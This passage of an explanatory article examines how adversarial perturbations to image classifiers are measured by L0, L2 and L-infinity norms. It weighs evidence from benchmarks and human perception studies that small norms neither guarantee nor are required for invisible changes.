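# Measuring the cost of adversarial perturbations: norms, frequency-domain energy and visible distortion

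## Adversarial perturbations and the norms that measure them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose parameters engineers fit to large collections of labelled photographs. The network receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels high and 224 wide has a red, a green and a blue brightness at every pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Researchers usually scale these values to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). The network computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score.

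An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, although the model classified the original correctly. The adversarial perturbation, written δ, is the altered input minus the original. For example, suppose a network correctly labels a photograph x of a golden retriever. An attacker who knows the network's parameters adds a positive or negative number to each of the photograph's 150,528 values. Each number has a magnitude of at most 4/255, or four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The altered picture, x + δ, still shows a golden retriever, but the network labels it a container ship.

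Almost all ordinary networks fail in this way. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public benchmark that tests classifiers against such attacks, and sets out the rules that most of the field now follows. In the results that Croce and colleagues publish with their software, a standard network called ResNet-50 labels 76.52% of test photographs correctly, and 0.00% when an attack may change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

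Their definition of a successful attack has two conditions. Let x be an input with d values and correct label y, let f(x)_c be the score for label c, and let Δ be the set of changes the attacker may make. Then δ is a successful adversarial perturbation if

argmax_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y, and δ ∈ Δ.

Running the network shows whether it errs. Choosing Δ is the hard part, because an attacker with no limit could replace the image of the dog with a photograph of a ship. Limiting the change requires a way to measure its size, and most research uses a norm.

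### Three norms

The general formula, for a perturbation with entries δ₁ to δ_d, is ‖δ‖_p = (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p). Three versions dominate the literature:

- L0: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of entries with δᵢ ≠ 0
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²)
- L-infinity: ‖δ‖_∞ = max |δᵢ|

The perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) of a four-value image has an L0 norm of 2, an L2 norm of 0.05 and an L-infinity norm of 0.04.

L0 is not a true norm, as *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) notes. Doubling every entry of δ doubles a true norm but leaves the number of changed entries the same. Papers also differ in what they count: *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* counts changed pixels, while the survey by Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, counts changed dimensions, of which a colour pixel has three. The L0 figures below are counts of changed values, not pixels.

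The perturbation an attacker produces depends on the norm. Suppose, for simplicity, that the correct label's lead over its nearest rival is a weighted sum of the input values, with weight wᵢ on value i. Under an L-infinity limit ε, the best attack moves every value by the full ε against the sign of its weight, which cuts the lead by ε Σ|wᵢ|. Under an L2 limit, the best change is proportional to the weights and cuts the lead by ε√(Σwᵢ²). Under an L0 limit, the attacker changes only the few values that have the most effect. If each weight has size 0.01, moving all 150,528 values by 4/255 cuts the lead by about 23.6, though each value contributes less than 0.00016.

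Goodfellow and colleagues thought that this accumulation of tiny effects explained adversarial examples, and Li and colleagues give that explanation as a main reason for preferring L-infinity. It cannot be the whole explanation, since later attacks succeeded by changing a single pixel.

### The smallest change, or a fixed budget

Researchers use a norm in two ways. They can search for the smallest ‖δ‖ that makes the network err, which gives a distance for each image. Or they can fix a budget ε and measure robust accuracy, the share of images on which no δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε causes an error. The distances contain more information, because they determine robust accuracy at any budget. If four images need L2 changes of at least 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 0.5 and 25% at a budget of 1.0. Benchmarks nonetheless report robust accuracy at a fixed ε, because a single percentage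 makes models easy to rank.

Nobody can compute either quantity exactly for a large network. Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard under norm limits even for a network with one layer, so evaluators run attacks and accept an upper bound on robust accuracy. The main attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the image slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error and, whenever δ exceeds the norm limit, moves it back to the nearest permitted point. RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks: two variants of PGD, one that minimises the norm of δ, and one that doesn't use the network's gradients. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

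A stronger attack gives a tighter bound. In a small demonstration on 50 images with a budget of 8/255, Croce and colleagues measured 58% robust accuracy under plain PGD. They then tried two of AutoAttack's four components. The network had classified 46 of the 50 unperturbed images correctly. One component made it misclassify 19 of those, and the other made it misclassify one of the remaining 27, which left 26 of 50 correct, a robust accuracy of 52%.

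The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model makes the error the attacker intended. *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2020) describes the usual procedure as crafting adversarial examples at a constant distance from the originals, then reporting the fraction that the network misclassifies. The denominator needs to be stated because the rate depends on it. In the demonstration above, the success rate is 20 in 46 (43%) among images the network originally classified correctly, and 24 in 50 (48%) if its four original mistakes also count as successes.

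A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. On RobustBench's norm leaderboards, the attacker wants the network to output any wrong label, knows the whole network, and may make any change to the input whose norm is within the budget.

Adversarial training, the most studied defence, trains a model on perturbed inputs generated during training, with their correct labels. It reduces accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design. On the benchmark's largest track, the adversarially trained models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

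The budgets have barely changed in years, and the tracks that Bunzel analysed in 2026 use the values that Croce and colleagues adopted in 2020. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32 by 32 pixel colour images in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Norm | Budget ε | Robust models counted by Bunzel | Highest robust accuracy listed by Croce and colleagues |
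|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 8/255 | 98 | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | 20 | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity | 8/255 | 38 | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity | 4/255 | 30 | 59.68% |

For comparison, the ordinary network on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack at 8/255.

Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the perturbation budget ε. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results on CIFAR-100 at four L-infinity budgets. With ten-step PGD adversarial training, robust accuracy was 23.78% at 8/255, 15.61% at 12/255, 10.93% at 16/255 and 4.13% at 32/255.

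### Converting between the norms

If k values each change by the same amount a, the L2 norm is a√k. For any perturbation at all,

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √‖δ‖₀ · ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖_∞.

On the 224 by 224 image, √d is about 388, so a change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 norm of (8/255) × 388, or about 12.2. Changing a small number of values can give nearly the same norm if each change is large enough, as the third row shows.

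| Change to a 224 by 224 colour image | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 4/255 | 150,528 | 6.09 | 0.016 |
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 150,528 | 12.17 | 0.031 |
| A black square of 7 by 7 pixels turns white | 147 | 12.12 | 1 |
| One black pixel turns white | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

Each of the two CIFAR-10 budgets therefore allows some changes that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by the full L-infinity budget of 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. An attacker held to that L2 budget can change only 254 values by 8/255, or all of them by about 2.3/255. But the attacker can change a single value by 0.5, almost sixteen times what the L-infinity budget allows. Bunzel calls the L2 budget the weaker threat, which is consistent with the smaller loss of ordinary accuracy on that track (3.5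 points against 7.6). That ranking depends on the two values of ε, and a large enough L2 budget would reverse it.

The L2 norm also depends on image size. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image and 12.17 on a 224×224 RGB image, while the L-infinity norm is 8/255 on both. Li and colleagues say this is why researchers who work with several resolutions often prefer L-infinity. They also mention dividing the L2 norm by the number of values n to correct for size, but warn that this may understate the distortion when n is large. It does so for a uniform change of size a, because the L2 norm is a√n and dividing by n leaves a/√n, which shrinks as the image grows. Dividing by √n instead gives the root-mean-square change, which is a for any image size. Its square is the mean squared distance used by the library in *Foolbox* (2017).

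The scale of the values can also cause confusion. For the same picture, the L2 norm of 12.17 on a scale of 0 to 1 becomes about 3,104 on a scale of 0 to 255. *Foolbox* avoids this by dividing every value by its permitted range before measuring.

### Three questions about cost

These norms measure how much the input's values change. People who quote a norm usually care about something else: whether an observer would notice the change, whether the input still means the same thing, or how hard the change is for the attacker to make.

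The answers can differ. A strip of tape across a stop sign is cheap and easy to see, but drivers still read the sign. A hurried clerk may not notice a decimal point missing from a photographed invoice, even though the change can multiply the bill by a hundred. In the spam problem that Lowd and Meek studied before the deep-learning work began, the attacker rewrites a message that the filter blocks. As Li and colleagues recount, two rewritten messages may both get through while only one still serves the spammer's purpose, so the cost should include damage to that purpose.

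Each question also needs different evidence. To test visibility, an experimenter has to show people the original and the altered version under stated viewing conditions and find out whether they can tell them apart. To test meaning, the experimenter only has to ask people what the altered input is, without showing them the original. The effort and resources an attacker needs depend on tools, access and aims, which a viewing experiment can't measure.

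Papers differ on whether a perturbation budget should keep changes imperceptible or preserve the true label. Li and colleagues say the convention in deep learning is to require changes that people cannot perceive. Croce and colleagues take their values of ε from earlier papers, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the permitted set. They also run separate leaderboards for common corruptions such as fog, which people can see but which should not change the label. They concede that robustness to small norm-limited changes is "a necessary but not sufficient notion of robustness".

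A network that keeps the same label under every perturbation of a natural photograph within the budget may still classify images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four ImageNet networks adversarially trained at 4/255. They generated 1,008 images, each given confident but conflicting labels by two of the networks, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images generated using a given network, that network matched individual participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. These figures do not describe ordinary photographs, because the images were designed to make the networks disagree. But 17 other robust networks, not used to make the images,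 also agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other, at an average of 67.3% against 81.3%.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), one of the papers that did most to establish the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms, introduced stronger attacks under all three. It used these norms mainly because earlier work had already settled on them. The paper acknowledges that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity" and leaves the search for a better metric to others.

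## Why a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for an invisible change

Papers on attacks often treat a change as invisible if its norm is within a set budget and visible if it is not. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 relied on norms of pixel values. About a fifth of the 27 assumed, without evidence, that the norm matched human perception. Half used it because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason.

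The formula itself gives reason to doubt that the norm measures visibility. What a person sees depends on how the entries of δ are arranged and on the original image x, but the formula sums over the entries regardless of their order and does not include x.

### Rearranging the entries

Take a plain mid-grey picture, 224 by 224 pixels in colour, and three perturbations that each move every value by 8/255:

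- A uniform brightening, in which every entry of δ is +8/255.
- Noise, in which a coin toss decides the sign of each entry.
- A legible outline, with +8/255 inside the shape of a large letter A and −8/255 everywhere else.

All three perturbations have the same L0, L2 and L-infinity norms, but they look quite different. The first gives a slightly lighter grey, which is hard to notice without the original alongside. The second gives a fine grain. In the third, the letter is 16 brightness steps lighter than its background along a continuous edge, and a viewer can read it.

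Shuffling the entries turns the letter into noise, and flipping the negative signs turns it into the brightening. Neither operation changes any |δᵢ|, so the sum stays the same. There are 2^150,528 perturbations that move every value by exactly 8/255, and all of them have the same size under every Lp norm. Choosing a different p or reporting several norms together therefore doesn't distinguish them.

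Whether real viewers notice a change depends partly on its position. When Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in a photograph of a cat, the median viewer noticed scattered changes at 62 brightness steps and changes around the cat's eyes at 37.

The original argument for L-infinity concerned digital sensors more than human vision. Sensors round brightness to discrete steps, so they cannot register a change below a certain size at any one pixel. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes this argument but calls L-infinity "a reasonable but arbitrary choice". It uses L2 instead, noting that the number of changed pixels also matters to human observers. That is a fair point in favour of L2, but neither norm accounts for where those pixels are.

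### The same noise on sky and on grass

The same perturbation δ can be easy to see in one photograph and hard to see in another, even though its norm is the same in both. The distance between x + δ and x is ‖δ‖ for any image x. In a clear sky, neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, so noise of plus or minus eight steps is the only texture there. In a lawn, neighbouring pixels may already differ by dozens of steps, so the same noise is hard to find. Vision researchers call this effect masking, in which strong, similar content close to a change makes the change less visible.

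The problem also arises within a single photograph. A 50×50-pixel patch of this noise has an L2 norm of 2.72 whether it sits on the sky or on the grass. In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) objects more generally that a norm treats all pixels alike, although people rely more on some, such as those that form edges.

### Large norms that hardly anyone would notice

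Suppose the left half of a 224 by 224 picture is black and the right half is white. Shifting the picture one pixel to the right and filling the vacated column with black turns 224 pixels from white to black, so 672 values change by 1. The L2 norm of this change is √672, or about 25.9, more than twice the largest L2 norm possible under an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Its L-infinity norm is 1, the maximum. Yet hardly anyone would notice that the boundary had moved.

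A shift of ten pixels raises the L2 norm to about 82 and leaves the L-infinity norm at 1, so L-infinity does not distinguish a tiny shift from a large one. Finer detail makes the L2 norm of a shift larger. In a picture of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, a one-pixel shift reverses every value. The L2 norm is then 388, the largest possible for an image of this size, but the result is still a field of fine stripes.

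Slightly rotating or shifting a natural picture can produce a large norm too. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) measured two 32 by 32 pictures, a dog and a horse, that a network misclassified after such a change. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the L2 and L-infinity norms were at least 15.83 and 0.87. These minimum norms are roughly 32 and 28 times the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 0.5 and 8/255.

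Attackers can exploit this gap. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and translations of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction, which is three pixels on a CIFAR-10 image. They tried 775 combinations of 31 angles and five positions along each axis, and counted an image as correctly classified only if the network was right on all of them. MNIST, in the table below, is a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits.

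| Dataset | Training | Unaltered images | One random rotation and translation | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| MNIST | Adversarial, L-infinity | 98.65% | 88.02% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, L-infinity | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |

Adversarial training under an L-infinity budget helped very little on CIFAR-10 and made things worse on MNIST. A 30-degree rotation is obvious next to the original, so these figures apply to images that look similar, a looser standard than invisibility. Translations alone are closer to the one-pixel example, and they did less damage. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was still 66.17% accurate under them, and the adversarially trained one was 59.02% accurate.

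Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, start from the same observation about one-pixel shifts and build a subtler attack on it. Their method gives each pixel of the new image a small displacement, Δu across and Δv down, and takes that pixel's colour from the displaced position in the original, blending the four nearest pixels when the position falls between them. An optimiser then chooses the displacements to minimise

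L_adv + τ · L_flow, with τ = 0.05.

L_adv is large until the network outputs the attacker's chosen label. L_flow adds up, over all pairs of neighbouring pixels, the length of the difference between their displacements. Neighbours that have the same displacement add nothing, so the one-pixel shift has zero penalty, and the attacks with the lowest penalty are smooth warps.

These warps fooled ordinary networks on 98.8% to 100% of attempts. Against adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, they succeeded 28% to 50% of the time, compared with 1% to 23% for two standard attacks on pixel values. Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 people warped and original photographs side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The viewers chose the warped photograph 47% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the warps were perfectly realistic. This is good evidence that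 the warps look natural, but a viewer can find both pictures realistic and still see that they differ.

### The claim in both directions

Sharif and colleagues argue that, with the usual norms and thresholds, a small distance between two images is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look similar. Let D be a distance between images, ε a threshold, and C the condition D(x, x + δ) ≤ ε. C is necessary for similarity if every pair of images that looks similar satisfies it, and sufficient if every pair that satisfies it looks similar.

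Rotations and translations show that a small norm is not necessary. The letter on the grey picture, at 8/255, is already a counterexample to sufficiency if viewers should see no difference. Sharif and colleagues go further, with experiments in which people misread images within their thresholds. They do not claim that previously published adversarial examples were visible. An attack algorithm may happen to produce inconspicuous noise, but the budget does not guarantee it.

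When a small norm is not necessary for a change to be invisible, an attacker who uses only small-norm perturbations misses other inconspicuous attacks, and a defender who trains only against those perturbations leaves the network open to the others. When a small norm is not sufficient, an attacker may produce a change that a guard would spot. The defender may be worse off, because adversarial training could then teach the network to give labels that people would reject.

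Combining a norm limit with a second condition can admit more invisible changes or exclude visible ones, but not both. If a benchmark permits any change that has a small norm or is a slight rotation, it covers rotated images but still admits every visible change with a small norm. Requiring both a small norm and a second condition could exclude those visible changes, but it would still exclude the one-pixel shift, which is invisible but has a large norm.

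Borji repeats the claim four years later, writing that a slight rotation can produce a large norm and that a small norm can accompany a large change in what people see. His examples of the second case are removing important edges and changing a single pixel. Both can be small in L0, and perhaps in L2, but erasing a black line on white paper has an L-infinity norm of 1. These examples are therefore weak evidence that a small L-infinity norm can accompany a large visible change, and a faint but legible pattern is a better example.

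### The case for keeping norm budgets

Engstrom and colleagues criticise the norm convention but accept that images close enough in a norm look alike. This is easy to prove for L-infinity. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255. If every entry of δ is smaller in magnitude than half a step, rounding removes the whole perturbation and the file is identical to the original, whatever the photograph or the pattern of δ. Some L-infinity ball therefore contains only invisible changes, and the dispute is over how large it can be.

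Sharif and colleagues concede that thresholds lower than theirs might be sufficient for an invisible change. On CIFAR-10 they used 0.1 for L-infinity and 6 for L2, about 3 and 12 times today's usual budgets. They add that a lower threshold might also rule out successful attacks, but this is less of a concern for ordinary networks, which already fail at the usual budgets.

Shrinking the ball deals with rearrangement and masking by setting the budget for the most visible arrangement on the plainest picture. Suppose a letter on clear sky becomes visible at 2/255 and noise on grass at 16/255. A safe budget is then below 2/255, which excludes noise on grass almost eight times as strong that nobody would see. A smaller ball can therefore make a small norm sufficient for invisibility, but exceeding the budget becomes an even weaker sign that a change is visible, and the one-pixel shift is still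 far outside the ball. Shrinking the ball doesn't work for L0, because its smallest non-zero value is 1 and even a single changed pixel can be a bright dot on a black screen.

Sharif and colleagues discuss a gentler remedy, giving each image its own threshold. Grass could then have a higher threshold than sky, which answers the masking objection when the two are in separate photographs. This does not solve the problem of rearrangement. Sen and colleagues tested a hypothesis that already allowed a separate threshold for every image, and the example of the cat's eyes was still evidence against it because both sets of changes were made to the same photograph.

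Convenience is another strong argument for norms. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, notes that they are convenient to implement and to study mathematically. To return a perturbation δ to an L-infinity ball of radius ε, an attack program only has to clip each entry to the range from −ε to ε. For an L2 ball, it multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, point out that attacks evaluate the distance a great many times, so speed matters and nobody can consult a person at every step. Their search algorithm partly avoids this problem by asking a person only to pick the candidates that look closest to the original, and it can find a misclassified image after about ten such questions.

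Gradient attacks also work well within norm balls, so the resulting scores are easier to trust. With rotations and translations, Engstrom and colleagues found that 200 gradient steps left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 62.69% accuracy, while trying all 775 combinations reduced it to 2.80%. Relying on gradients would therefore have overstated the network's robustness by about 60 percentage points. Exhaustive search was feasible only because an angle and two offsets describe the whole attack. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) lists fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects as attacks that are hard even to specify mathematically. It concludes that any single, simply defined type of perturbation is probably not enough.

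Norms also make it possible to prove that a label will not change. In the simplified weighted-sum network described earlier, no change within 4/255 can reduce the correct label's lead by more than 23.6. If the lead is 25, the label will survive every permitted perturbation, including those no attack program would try. At 8/255 the largest possible reduction is 47.2, so the label is no longer guaranteed to survive. Certification methods for real networks are more complex, but they also need a set of perturbations with a simple mathematical description. No such description yet exists for the set of all changes a person would not notice.

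This convenience explains why a researcher might sensibly use a norm, but it is not evidence that the norm tracks visibility. Rearrangement, masking and the one-pixel shift are still counterexamples.

Goodfellow also argues for L-infinity in particular. Two MNIST digits, a 7 and a 9, differ by an L2 norm of 3.21. Moving every value of a digit by 0.3 towards mid-grey gives a larger L2 norm, 8.4, but leaves the digit readable. L-infinity is larger for the change from one digit to another (0.996) than for the shift towards grey (0.3). It therefore helps to judge whether a change preserves the label, but not whether the change is visible, since anyone can see that the greyed digit has faded.

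The most modest defence of the norm budget, which Croce and colleagues adopt, treats robustness within it as a minimum requirement. If a network changes its answer when nobody can see a difference, it has a fault, even if the norm is a poor general measure of visibility. An evaluator can check whether the change is visible by looking at the altered image. The one-pixel shift is no objection to this defence, which is compatible with many invisible changes lying outside the norm ball. The ball must still be small enough to exclude changes that alter what the image shows, because otherwise a network could fail the test for correctly changing its answer. Passing the test is also little evidence of robustness outside the ball. Engstrom and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that had been adversarially trained to meet this kind of requirement, and rotations and translations reduced its accuracy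 to 6.02%.

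## What people notice in experiments

The examples so far prove that a norm cannot accurately measure the visibility of every change, but it takes an experiment to find out how large a change must be before people see it. Psychologists call the smallest change an observer detects under stated viewing conditions the just-noticeable difference (JND). Sen and colleagues measured the JND for thirty perturbations and used the results to test every Lp norm at once.

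### Raising a perturbation until it shows

The experiment used three ImageNet photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels with 268,203 colour values. Each photograph was changed in ten directions. Eight of these moved every value in a chosen set by the same number of brightness steps, *a*, raising dark values and lowering bright ones. The sets ranged from a single red value to the whole picture, and included scattered dots, centred rectangles and the area around the animal's eyes. The other two directions came from attacking the Inception V3 network with projected gradient descent (PGD) and with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every value by the same amount in a single step.

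Participants first saw the original, then pressed one arrow key to strengthen the perturbation one step at a time and another to weaken it. They were told to submit the picture as soon as it looked different. In the eight designed directions, anyone who still saw no difference at 128 steps could give up, and many did when the perturbation changed only one value.

Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Four of the 34 trials were attention checks, in which the picture suddenly became very noisy at notch 20. The researchers dropped anyone who missed that moment by more than two notches on any check, which left 42 people.

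If some norm matched human perception, each original would have a single threshold under that norm. All the just-noticeable versions of the cat would then be equally far from the original cat, whatever the direction of change. The test doesn't require anyone to know the threshold in advance. The medians, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, were far apart:

| Original | Norm | One direction | Another direction |
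|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | L1 (sum of absolute changes) | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 | FGSM: 1,068,581 |
| Macaw | L2 | PGD: 1,049 | Every value: 4,402 |
| Cat | L-infinity | 8 by 12 pixel box: 35 | 101 by 101 pixel box: 12 |

L0 also fails to predict what people notice. For each set of values, participants had a separate threshold for how far the values had to move, whereas L0 predicts that people notice a change once enough values have moved, however little each one moves.

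The panda's L1 figure, divided by the image's 268,203 values, is 4.0 brightness steps per value. The median participant therefore noticed FGSM noise on the panda at almost exactly 4/255, the budget that ImageNet benchmarks use. This result comes from one photograph, and participants could switch back to the original, but it does not support the idea that 4/255 is safely invisible.

To cover every value of p, not only the four already ruled out, Sen and colleagues used the comparison described earlier, between 288 red values scattered over the cat and 288 around its eyes. When 288 values each move by a, the norm is a × 288^(1/p), so for any given p, equal norms require equal a. The medians were 62 steps for the scattered values and 37 for those around the eyes. If the two placements were equally visible, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 100,000 experiments. A similar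 comparison on the panda gave 57.5 steps for 288 scattered red values and 31 for 96 scattered pixels that changed in all three colours.

On the panda image, participants noticed a change to the central 101 by 101 square at a median of 6 steps, but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. At 8 steps, most people saw the change to the square and most missed the change to the whole picture, which includes the square. Removing part of a perturbation can never increase an Lp norm, yet here it made the perturbation easier to see. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the panda's black and white fur.

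They put three alternatives through the same test, and all three failed:

- Earth mover's distance, the least total movement that turns one image's histogram of values into the other's, was much larger at the threshold for a change to every value of the cat than for a small box.
- SSIM, a score that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, gave different thresholds on the panda for FGSM and for a change to every value.
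- The L2 distance between Inception V3's internal features had a median of 1.8 for scattered red values on the macaw and 13.6 for PGD.

The last failure is unsurprising because the PGD perturbation was built to disturb that same network. It is evidence against measuring an attack with the features of the network under attack, but weaker evidence about network features in general.

Sen and colleagues also tested which measure came closest. They divided each just-noticeable distance by the distance from the original to an all-black picture, and the results varied least for the pixel 3-norm. The cat's two boxes show why a value of p between 2 and infinity might do well. At the median thresholds, the larger box has 3.5 times the L2 norm of the smaller one (2,099 against 594), but only about a third of its L-infinity norm. Their 3-norms are closer, at 375 and 231.

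This ranking is weaker evidence than the refutations. It uses absolute differences between thresholds, so thresholds at 1% and 3% of the all-black distance count as varying exactly as much as thresholds at 10% and 12%, although the first pair differs threefold. The 3-norm still cannot distinguish the cat's eyes from scattered dots.

Three photographs can refute the claim that a norm always works, since one counterexample is enough, but they would be too few to establish that a norm works. The uncontrolled screens can't explain the differences between directions, because the same people judged all of them. They do make the thresholds themselves less reliable, since 37 steps on one laptop may look like 50 on another. Participants could also switch back and forth between versions, which probably helped them see fainter differences than an inspector would catch. Sen and colleagues acknowledge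 that a real inspector may never see the original.

### Rating and ranking the damage

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, controlled the viewing conditions. They cropped twelve ImageNet photographs to 299 by 299 pixels and ran six attacks on each at five strengths, which gave 360 attacked images. Eighteen people with tested eyesight viewed the images in a calibrated laboratory, on the same model of monitor and from a fixed distance. The original was always on the left and the attacked version on the right, and the viewers knew this. They rated the damage on a scale from 5 (imperceptible) to 1 (very annoying), where 4 meant perceptible but not annoying.

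The researchers averaged the ratings for each image and used two kinds of correlation to compare these averages with three norms and fifteen published measures of image fidelity. Rank correlation depends only on how well a measure puts the images in the same order as the viewers did. Linear correlation shows how closely the ratings follow the measure's values, after fitting a curve to relate the two.

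| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Most Apparent Distortion (MAD) | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| L2 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| L0 | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| L-infinity | 0.645 | 0.517 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that Lp norms are unsuitable and that fidelity measures should replace them. Their results support this for L-infinity, which came last in both rank and linear correlation, but not for L2, which tied for second out of eighteen in rank correlation and beat seven of the fifteen fidelity measures in linear correlation.

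The tie with PSNR is no coincidence. For values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(√d / ‖δ‖₂).

All the images had the same number of values, d, so PSNR, the second-best fidelity measure in the study, was equivalent to the L2 norm on a logarithmic scale. A larger L2 norm always meant a lower PSNR, so the two measures had to rank the images identically. PSNR did better on linear correlation only because its logarithmic scale suited the fitted curve.

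L2 did well here and badly in the experiment by Sen and colleagues, probably because the perturbations differed. Sen and colleagues deliberately varied the arrangement, using boxes, dots and eyes. Fezza and colleagues used six attacks that all follow the gradients of one network. Such attacks tend to produce similar-looking noise, so the differences viewers saw were mostly differences in strength. The strengths also ranged from invisible to severe. A measure can order that whole range well and still be unreliable between ratings of 4 and 5, where an attacker's perturbations must fall to stay hidden.

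Salamati and colleagues found a similar pattern with rankings. Twenty people each saw ten original pictures from CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, and for each original they picked the five closest from up to 20 misclassified versions. On average, a participant's five choices differed from the group's by 0.73 of a choice, while the five versions with the smallest L1 norms differed by 1.18.

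Salamati and colleagues take this as evidence that people agree with each other and that the norm ranks images differently from people. Both are true, but the gap between the norm and people is modest. A random selection of five images from 20 would differ from the group's by 3.75 choices on average, so the L1 norm performed much closer to a human participant than to chance. All the candidates for a given picture came from a single algorithm, so their perturbations probably resembled one another.

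The search algorithm described earlier also uses choices of this kind. In each round, the program blacks out any candidates that the network still classifies correctly, and it generates the next batch around the ones the person picks. The person only has to choose between pictures, which people find easier than giving a number for how different two pictures look.

### Naming what the picture shows

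People may notice a change to a picture and still recognise its subject. Sharif and colleagues tested for a more serious failure, in which people no longer see the same thing. They ran three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L-infinity, with 399 participants in all. Each participant labelled 25 small pictures, choosing from ten labels, and rated their own confidence. In each study, one group saw unaltered pictures, another saw adversarial examples made to fool a network, and a third saw pictures that the researchers had altered, within the same norm threshold, to mislead people as well.

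Nobody saw both versions of a picture. If separate groups label the original and the altered version differently, the two cannot look alike. If the groups agree, the versions probably look alike, but this is weaker evidence because people would still label a photograph of a horse "horse" if it had a visible scratch across it.

The L0 study used 75 handwritten digits from MNIST. After the researchers changed about 31 of the 784 pixels (4%), people named the original digit only 3% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 10%, so most participants were reading a different digit rather than guessing. Across the studies, people often saw different digits or objects in two pictures even when the difference between the pictures was within the thresholds.

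*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button to the ten labels in its own naming task, because when a perturbation has destroyed most of the picture, people forced to choose a label may guess correctly without recognizing it. This matters for scores near 10%, which guessing alone could produce, but it does not weaken the 3% result, since lucky guesses would have raised that score.

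Sen and colleagues' more substantial objection is that people notice a small change in a normal-sized photograph long before they would call the object something else. Sharif and colleagues used thumbnails 28 or 32 pixels wide, though they also showed them enlarged. A naming test can therefore prove that a norm threshold is too loose, but not that it is tight enough to hide a change.

The same distinction limits a result from Salamati and colleagues, who trained MNIST networks to resist L-infinity changes of various sizes, then attacked them with FGSM and with their own search. On the network trained for changes of up to 0.1, FGSM succeeded on 10% of attempts and their search on 73.3%. But their search ignored the L-infinity limit, and they counted an altered digit as a success if a person could still read it. The result is evidence that the networks misclassify legible digits outside the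 norm ball, but it doesn't show whether people would have noticed the alterations. FGSM is also a weak attack because it takes only one step.

### Spotting an altered picture without the original

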